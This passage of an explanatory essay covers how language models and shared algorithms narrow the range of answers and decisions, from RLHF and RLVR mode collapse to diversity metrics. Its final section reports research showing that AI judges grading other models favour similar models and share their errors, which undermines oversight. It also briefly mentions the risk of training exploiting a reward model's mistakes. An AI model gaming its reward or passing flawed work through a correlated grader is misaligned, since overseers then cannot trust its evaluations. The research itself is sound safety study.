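| Google results | 3,110 |
| GPT-5, the most varied system | 2,621 |
| Average system when given web pages to draw on | about 1,600 |
| Average system answering from memory | about 940 |

Search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, so GPT-5's answers were about 16% less varied than the search results. (The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and puts GPT-5 18.7% below Google.) The true gap is probably larger, because the search used only the name of the topic and the variety of the web pages was underestimated even after the adjustment for sample size.

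However, any claim that differs from the others raises the score, even if it is false, and the web has many false claims. Few people would read 40 pages about the Falklands War, either. The comparison is between what many people would see in total if they opened different search results and what they would see if they asked a chatbot in different ways. If nearly all of them click on the first result, search could easily be more uniform than the chatbot.

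In three of the four model families that Wright and colleagues tested, newer models made more varied claims than older ones, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. For one-word answers, however, Parikh's census found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next, while some of the newest Claude models became less so. It found no clear overall trend among models of similar size. The two findings are compatible, because a newer model can mention more facts about trees in a long essay and still answer "oak" when it has only one word. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested newer leading models and found that they still often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

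The narrowing is also uneven. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues could check, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia, and for no country did they match the local-language one significantly better. Students in Lagos and Lyon who ask in English about an event in Russia will therefore both tend to get English speakers' account of it.

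### A better algorithm and worse hires

When the output is a decision, convergence affects people who never used the system. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two hiring firms can each do better by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Three people apply to two firms. Asha is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each hires one person, the highest on its list who is still available. If each firm's own staff rank the applicants, they put Asha first 60% of the time, and the two firms' staff make their mistakes independently. If the firms share an algorithm, it puts her first 70% of the time. In both cases, when Asha isn't first, she is equally likely to be second or third.

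If both firms rely on their staff, the first to choose hires Asha 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it hires one of the ordinary applicants, and the second firm chooses between Asha and the other. The second firm's staff prefer Asha in 70% of these cases. They rank her first in 60%, and they rank her second in 20%, but in half of that 20% the first firm has already hired the applicant they ranked above her. One of the two firms therefore hires Asha in 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% of cases.

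If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires Asha 70% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm works from the same faulty list, and she is next on it only half the time. One of the firms therefore hires her in 70% + (30% × 50%) = 85% of cases. The algorithm is better than either firm's staff, but the second firm no longer assesses the applicants independently.

Neither firm can escape by acting alone. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring Asha, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

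| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 42.5% instead of 44%. The market would do best if the firms used different methods, which would get Asha hired 91% of the time. But the firm that kept its staff would gain by switching to the algorithm.

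With these staff, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts Asha first between about 67% and 76% of the time. If it were less accurate, a firm would have no reason to adopt it once its rival had. If it were more accurate, firms sharing it would find her more often than two separate teams do.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small too. In one with two firms, the hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used their staff instead of the algorithm. In another with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also shows that results can improve drastically when firms use the algorithm's output strategically instead of following its recommendation. The example is therefore better as a warning against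 judging a shared system one user at a time than as a forecast of the losses.

### Rejected by everyone

The trap harms firms. Applicants may worry more about a program that rejects them wherever they apply. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if the decisions were unrelated

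If two employers each reject half of all applicants and their decisions are unrelated, 25% of applicants are rejected by both. If the employers use identical programs, 50% are rejected by both, so the measure is 2 (50% divided by 25%).

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. Using credit and census data, they trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same individuals more often, but error rates were almost identical, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that checks only for racial bias could also miss it.

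Building systems on the same large general-purpose model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one such model, CLIP, overlapped less in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected.

Different language models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions with more options, the rate was 42% across 349 models, compared with 13% for random guesses.

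The same paper simulated the possible effect on applicants. Twenty language models rated 60 real résumés for a range of jobs. Each simulated employer picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview.

That contrast makes the problem look worse than it is. All the simulated employers were filling the same job, so if each had judged perfectly, they would have picked the same quarter of applicants and left 75% without an interview. A low exclusion rate can just mean that employers are making many different mistakes.

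In the paper's fuller simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs and could choose between offers. When every firm used the same model, the firms hired weaker applicants than under any other arrangement that used language models. But the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. People who could send only a few applications also did relatively better. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one under random rankings, but only about twice as likely when all firms shared a model.

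Evidence from real employers is only beginning to appear. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined decisions by pymetrics' screening models, some of which serve several companies. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screen for all ten. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on how strict the screens were. If ten independent screens each rejected half of all applicants, 0.1% would fail all ten, but if each rejected 72%, about 4% would. The paper concludes that the actual decisions were not independent.

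Hedden and Raghavan's reply, that a shared algorithm leaves the number of jobs unchanged, applies here too. They add that using different algorithms can also shut out the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants Ann, Bob, Cat and another ranks them Cat, Bob, Ann. Each hires its first choice, so Bob gets no job even though neither firm ranked him last. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Bob is left out again. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have given a job to the applicant rejected the year before.

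Hedden and Raghavan are right that a shared algorithm need not leave more people out of work, but the reason for a rejection also matters. They recount the case of Kyle Behm, whom employer after employer turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. One irrelevant criterion had shut him out of a whole job market, and he could not have changed that by trying harder. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to things that change, such as new qualifications. That would help a person with too few qualifications far more than it would have helped Behm.

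Their better answer is that a prejudice in one shared algorithm should be easier to find and remove than dozens of prejudices spread across dozens of firms. That requires somebody to be able to examine the algorithm's decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* describes its dataset as the first to follow the same applicants through real algorithmic decisions at several employers.

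## How training narrows the range of answers

Employers who share a screening program get the same decisions because they run the same software. Language models from rival developers are different software, and each could in principle answer an open question differently every time. The mathematics of post-training explains quite well why a single model stops varying its answers, but it explains much less about why separate models settle on the same one.

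### The end point of reward training

In the last step of RLHF, the model gains by giving answers that the reward model scores highly, and pays a KL penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. The ideal end point follows from those two quantities alone. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is a possible answer, and the sums run over all possible answers. π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to the answer, π(y) is its probability after training, and r(y) is its score. The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move away from their starting values. β sets how heavily the KL divergence counts against the average score, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

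*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant that enforces this.
2. At the maximum, a tiny change in any π(y) makes no difference, so the derivative is zero: r(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Solve for the logarithm: ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every answer.
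4. Take exponentials:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The star marks the optimum, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each value by their total turns them into probabilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any other set of probabilities falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

Suppose a model can recommend either taking an elderly parent in or choosing a care home, and 60% of annotators prefer the first answer. Reward models usually calculate the odds of preferring one answer to another as e raised to the difference between their scores. To fit a 60–40 split, the difference must be ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Training then multiplies the model's starting odds of giving the first answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β.

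| β | Share recommending taking the parent in, from a start of 50% | From a start of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

With β = 1 and an even start, the model reproduces the annotators' split. With β = 0.1, it gives the majority's answer about 98 times in 100, although two in five annotators still prefer the other one. Low values are realistic. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used 0.05 throughout, because it seemed to balance performance against the risk of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. (Values of β from different projects aren't strictly comparable, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Real training also stops short of the optimum.)

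If the annotators split 50–50, the two scores are equal and the multiplier is 1, so the starting odds don't change. A model that starts at 90 to 10 ends at 90 to 10, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point this out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and conclude that the objective usually specifies collapse, so a better optimisation method would only reach it more reliably.

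### Raters who like the familiar

The score should measure how good an answer is, but people also like what they know. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it more, and that text which is easy to process strikes them as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for the same tendency in a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and used base models to calculate how probable each answer was as ordinary text. More probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe this as

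r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

and estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, give or take 0.07. Substituting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training just raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the user can't easily reverse it. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. Two equally funny jokes that start with probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 94% and 6%.

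Those figures are an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α using the average probability per token and helpfulness ratings, while the formula needs the probability of the whole answer and the reward model's own scale. A positive α also doesn't prove that raters prefer text merely because it is familiar. They may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear prose is probably also higher-probability text. But as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, collecting more ratings won't remove the bias, because a larger sample only measures the same preference more precisely.

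### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who is asking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority gain a little, but students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal. The training comparisons don't capture this difference because they record which answer each person prefers, not how much is at stake for them. If 80% prefer other content, the difference in scores is ln 4. With β = 0.1, an assistant that was initially as likely to mention the grant as not would end up mentioning it in about one in a million answers.

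Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen answers, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

This rule can favour compromises. Suppose that 45% of annotators like "take the parent in" best, "it depends" second and "choose a care home" least, and that another 45% have the opposite order. The remaining 10% like "it depends" best and are evenly split between the other two. "It depends" is then preferred to each of the other answers by 55% to 45%, while the two firm answers tie with each other. If the model initially gave all three answers equally often, "it depends" would make up 79% of its answers after training at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05, even though only 10% of annotators ranked it first. This may partly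 explain why five models all took a cautious middle line on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness.

Hidden differences can also come from the instructions annotators follow. Developers often pool comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one, and the reward model has no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. Annotators who understand that their preferences are averaged can gain influence by misreporting them.

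### Repeating what succeeded

Developers now also train models on problems that a program can check, such as sums and coding tasks. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In practice, the right answers that were most likely before training often gain on the other right answers, although by the formula above they should all keep their starting proportions.

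Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this happens when training simply maximises the average reward. The push that an answer gets at each moment is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 20% and a wrong answer 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But A gets a push of 0.15 and B only 0.10, because the model produces A more often. Following their equations from that start gives these stages:

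| Wrong answer | Right answer A | Right answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 11% | 61% | 28% |
| 5% | 69% | 26% |
| 1% | 80% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 10% |

Answer B becomes more common while the model is still making many mistakes, then less common as an answer that is no better replaces it. Accuracy improves mostly early in training, while the range of answers narrows mostly late.

The collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable is so only when the average reward is the whole objective. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps A and B at their original ratio of 3 to 2. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They say that scoring answers as right or wrong doesn't itself favour concentration, which comes from the way training proceeds.

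Chance adds to the effect, since training can reward only the answers the model happens to produce. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, a solution with a probability of 30% appears at least once 94% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% only 8% of the time. As a solution becomes rarer, it has fewer chances to be rewarded and recover. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves in a simplified setting that the correct solutions a model already favours are more likely to gain probability, and gain more of it.

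D'Aliberti and colleagues measured the loss using puzzles with several right answers, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A program checked each answer and identified which solution it was, so rewording didn't count as variety. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three versions of reinforcement learning on five kinds of puzzle. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same puzzle became less likely to differ. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

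Leading models give an even narrower range of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 colouring puzzles and got every one right, but the eight attempts contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even with 512 attempts instead of eight, it missed many known solutions. Without a copy of the model from before its training, though, researchers can only infer why its range is so narrow.

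This loss matters in practice when a user can check answers and try again. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems and tested it on two harder sets. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its success rate in a single attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

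The researchers attribute the decline over many attempts to overtraining. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't expand what the model can solve, but it does keep strengthening the method the model already uses most. By the end, problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of the training, up from 16%. Such training does seem to teach something new, although other researchers had taken the decline as evidence that it doesn't. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number stopped being solvable.

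### Which stage is to blame?

Reinforcement learning was for some time the main suspected cause. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from models based on Meta's first LLaMA. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but their answers to any one prompt were substantially less varied. Because this comparison begins after supervised fine-tuning, it can't show how much variety that stage had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* complicated this explanation by finding that the two stages have different effects on the spread of a model's token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.

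Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could study earlier stages of training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released a copy after every stage. They compared three lines of models, all built from the same base model, on 15 tasks ranging from school maths to fiction. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the models' answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

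| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | not used |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of Think's loss of variety, while DPO caused much of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. A stage also can't remove variety that has already been lost. DPO removed 37% of the variety Instruct still had and 11% of what Think still had.

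This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study didn't vary the number of source models while keeping everything else the same. Instruct's fine-tuning also began from the fine-tuned Think model, so its figure of −38 includes a partial recovery from −62. Think's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and still restored a little variety, which is evidence against the claim that collapse is inevitable. On one set of school maths problems, though, the same stage reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

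The RL-Zero models solved only 50–61% of those maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, so RL-Zero's 93% is not enough reason on its own to skip the other stages.

Dierking and colleagues varied the training method rather than the data. They deliberately trained models to favour one side, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. With all three methods, the models favoured that side by default, even when the original model had leaned the other way. In the RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer back. Supervised fine-tuning produces the one-sided default without a reward. If every question in the training data has a single target answer, the model fits the data best by giving that answer a probability of 100%.

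Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples can instead widen the range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models start out more varied than the data and others less varied, and that fine-tuning can bring either closer to the data's spread.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's breadth than imitation does. Imitation shifts probability towards examples the model would rarely have written and away from what it knew, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers it already gives. This argument concerns the knowledge a model keeps across all prompts, and a model can keep all of that knowledge while giving the same answer every time it is asked a particular question.

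Any stage of training can narrow the range of answers if its examples or scores favour one answer, and the earliest stage to do so will look the most harmful. It therefore seems mistaken to look for a single stage that causes the narrowing.

### Why separate models choose the same answer

The formula for π* describes a single model and explains how its favourite answer comes to dominate. Which answer is the favourite depends on π₀ and r, which each developer produces separately. When six model families were asked for a random number up to 100, they had five different favourites. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models collapse onto different solutions to the puzzles in their study, so two models together cover more solutions than either does alone.

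Sharpening can push models together or apart, depending on whether they favour the same answer. Suppose two models choose among the same eight trees. Each names its favourite 30% of the time and each of the other seven 10% of the time. Training then raises these probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them, so each model names its favourite 97% of the time.

| | Chance that both name the same tree, before | After |
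|---|---|---|
| Both favour oak | 16% | 94% |
| One favours oak, the other maple | 12% | 0.8% |

Convergence between models needs something that gives them the same favourite to begin with. There are several candidates.

Developers train base models on much the same public text. People asked to name a tree often think of oak first, so what they write presumably favours oak too, and post-training could strengthen that shared tendency until nearly every model gives the same answer. Random numbers have no such obvious favourite, which may be why the models give different answers when asked for one. But word frequency alone can't explain why models asked to pick a word favour one as rare as "serendipity".

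Some models are also trained directly on other models' answers. Instruct's training data included text by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and one of the models that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested had been trained to follow instructions using answers from an earlier OpenAI model. A model trained this way can copy the odd habits of the model it learned from, along with its skills. This would explain how a rare word spreads from one company's models to another's, though not why the first company's models used it so often. Developers of open models document this training, but its extent in the leading closed models is mostly unknown.

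Raters could have a similar effect without copying. If people everywhere prefer familiar text, separate groups of raters will push separate models towards the same familiar answers. Developers will add to this effect if they give raters similar instructions, such as to prefer helpful and harmless answers. Zhang and colleagues' two estimates support the idea only indirectly, because they came from the same collection of ratings.

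Some agreement between models is harmless because it comes from shared skill. Competent models agree that 17 times 24 is 408 because that is the correct answer. But skill can't explain their agreement about trees, or why two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) repeated the one-word prompts but asked for the reply in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Individual models repeated themselves only slightly more than before. Mainly, they moved to answers that other models were already giving, although only six of the 44 models individually changed enough to rule out chance. The format can also give a model a new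 habit. For example, Claude Fable 5 always named cerulean as a colour in JSON, though it never did in ordinary chat.

XML, which models also learn to use when they call other software, narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did. Two other data formats, YAML and CSV, made no reliable difference across all the prompts, and plain square brackets increased the variety. Parikh infers that training models to use tools is mainly responsible. However, all four data formats made "serendipity" more common, so pretraining may also have taught models to associate data formats with standard answers. Either way, a program that calls a model through JSON probably gets more conventional answers than a person who chats with it.

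Some researchers suspect a deeper cause, known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that different models develop similar internal representations because they all learn about the same world. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether such models also reason alike. They gave 800 problems to 16 open models and scored how similarly two models' internal activity arranged the problems, where 1 means identically. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity first reveals whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Pairs of models were slightly more similar internally on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

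Two models with similar representations can therefore reach different conclusions. Much of the similarity isn't learned, since untrained models with random settings had a similarity score of 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. The drop in similarity in the later layers is weaker evidence that the models reason differently, because those layers also convert the result into each model's own set of tokens.

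None of these experiments separates the possible causes of convergence. That would require sets of models that differ in only one of those causes. The most likely explanation is that shared text and imitation lead models to favour the same answers, and post-training turns these mild preferences into fixed answers. If so, a developer could reduce convergence between models without changing the base model, by using post-training that strengthens these preferences less.

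### How much of the narrowing is improvement?

Post-training is meant to make bad answers rare, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give fewer different answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this benefit from real narrowing by comparing the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones.

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
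|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs, first set | 38% |
| Short Python programs, second set | under 10% |

The rest of the loss of variety came from errors disappearing, which is an improvement. The low figures for programs may make the models look better than they are, because scores for similarity of meaning work poorly on code. Measures designed for code suggested that the correct programs had also become more alike.

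Training can be worthwhile even when it causes a real loss of variety. On school maths problems, a single answer from the base model was right 56% of the time, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to about 80%. A single answer from the finished Think model was right 93% of the time, and voting added only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all the same. The trade-off was worse on questions that invite popular misconceptions, where voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception.

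The effect of a training reward also depends on how many good solutions a problem has. Gai and colleagues gave extra reward to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. This helped on arithmetic puzzles with many solutions and hurt on maths problems with few. Extra reward for likely answers had the opposite effects.

An AI judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, a gain for anyone who needs only one story. But while 16 of the base model's stories on the same prompt had as much variety as about 6.9 entirely different ones, 16 from the finished models had only as much as about 2.6.

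The defence is weakest on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes moral and political topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, and no answer key can sort the lost answers into mistakes and legitimate views. Think's remaining answers still contradicted one another fairly often, which could mean that several views survived or that the model was inconsistent. In the example of the elderly parent, though, the 40% of annotators who preferred the care home were not mistaken, and with β = 0.1 their answer almost disappears.

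## How to measure lost disagreement

Figures such as Think's 78% loss of variety depend on how researchers measure variety. The same answers can score high on one measure and low on another, so it is best to choose a measure based on why someone wants more than one answer.

| Reason for wanting several answers | What to measure | What the measurement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cancel when someone combines judges | Correlation between the judges' errors | Known outcomes |
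| Each judge may notice something new | New, correct points that each added judge contributes | Someone to check the points |
| The answers should represent a range of views | Distance between the system's answers and a population's | A survey or similar record |
| Each user's output should differ from other users' | How often two users get the same thing | Outputs weighted by use |

An error correlation converts directly into an effective number of judges, and critique overlap shows how much a second reviewer repeats, but neither measures variety across users. The simplest score for that is the chance that two randomly chosen users get the same answer, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the answers. If 95% of users get "oak", this chance is at least 90%. The shares should weight each model by its number of users. Parikh's census counts all 105 models equally, but the big laboratories'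 assistants, which presumably have most of the users, are also the most conventional.

### Scores for short answers

When software can tell exactly which answers match, the usual measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answer i and the result is in bits. Four equally common answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number, which Wright and colleagues used to compare chatbots with Google results.

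Entropy doesn't depend on what the answers are, so it can't show whether two models give the same ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the two models' answer distributions differ. It is the entropy of their pooled answers minus the average of their separate entropies.

| | Average entropy of each model | Entropy of the pooled answers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always name oak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
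| One always names oak, the other maple | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both name oak half the time and maple half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Low entropy in the first column indicates within-model convergence, and low divergence indicates between-model convergence. Only the pair in the top row has both.

The same divergence can measure how much a model's answers differ from a population's. In the imagined survey on housing a parent, 55% of respondents saw a firm duty, 30% saw a conditional duty, and 15% saw no duty.

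| Model's answers | Divergence from the survey |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the three views at random | 0.05 |
| Always recommends taking the parent in | 0.27 |
| Always replies that there is no such duty | 0.68 |

The random model comes closest, although its answers involve no reasoning. The divergence also treats the three views as unrelated categories. When the options form a scale, the Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues used is better because it accounts for how far apart the options are.

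A small divergence can arise by chance, so researchers need to know how large it would be if nothing had changed. Parikh put the same 31 prompts to 41 models in July 2026 and again in September and October. The average divergence between the two rounds was 0.031, but two random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028, so the models' answers had barely changed. Large values can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of scientific papers, using a related distance that also runs from 0 to 1. Almost every pair scored close to 1 because two random papers hardly overlap, so only changes over time were informative. The distances in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. According to the paper, biomedical papers have become artificially more similar because of a move towards a common format.

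A model can also capture what is typical of a group but lose much of what makes its members differ. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), survey answers simulated by Google's Gemini correlated at 0.59 with the average answer expected from people of a given profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the particular people it was imitating.

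To find out how unusual one model is among many, Parikh uses leave-one-out surprisal. Each answer gets a score based on how often all the *other* models gave it:

surprisal = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + V))

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers across all models, including the one under test. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would be infinitely surprising. Suppose the other models name a cheese 20 times, answering cheddar 17 times, gouda twice and brie once.

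| Model's answer | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| Cheddar | 0.35 bits |
| Gouda | 2.94 bits |
| Stilton, which nobody else named | 4.58 bits |

Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. Scores averaged over the census prompts ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

Phi-4 scores highest partly because some of its answers are wrong. 32% of its answers were given by no other model. Parikh classified 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Random sampling also raises the score. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 to 1.95, while Claude Fable 5, which reliably names gouda, stayed at about 1.8. Scoring only the most frequent answers is better for finding models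 with unusual preferences, and the original method is better for predicting what users will see.

### Correcting agreement for chance

With questions that have a right answer, it is tempting to count how often two models agree. But accurate models have to agree often, even if they have nothing in common except their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. The standard correction is

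corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the two models agree 95% of the time, the corrected figure is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72. The same 95% agreement gives very different corrected figures at other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of each model | Agreement by chance | Corrected score if they agree 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.72 |
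| 97% | 94.2% | 0.14 |

At 95% agreement, each model shares three quarters of its mistakes with the other, compared with the one tenth expected by chance. For two equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions, the corrected figure of 0.72 is also the correlation between their errors, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the correction to multiple-choice questions. Earlier versions counted two wrong answers as agreement even if the models had picked different options, and ignored how confident the models were. The new measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

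1. For each option, multiply the two models' probabilities. The sum over the options is the chance that both would pick the same one.
2. Average this over all the questions to get the observed agreement.
3. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. With m options per question, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).
4. Apply the same correction as before.

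Two models that each assign the right option an average probability of 60% on four-option questions would agree about 41% of the time by chance. A CAPA score of 0 means they agree at that rate, and a negative score means they agree less.

The measure is meant to test whether one AI system can safely supervise another. Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' work, and a grader is a poor safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark, without an answer key, free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Choosing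 a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality. These models are now old, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

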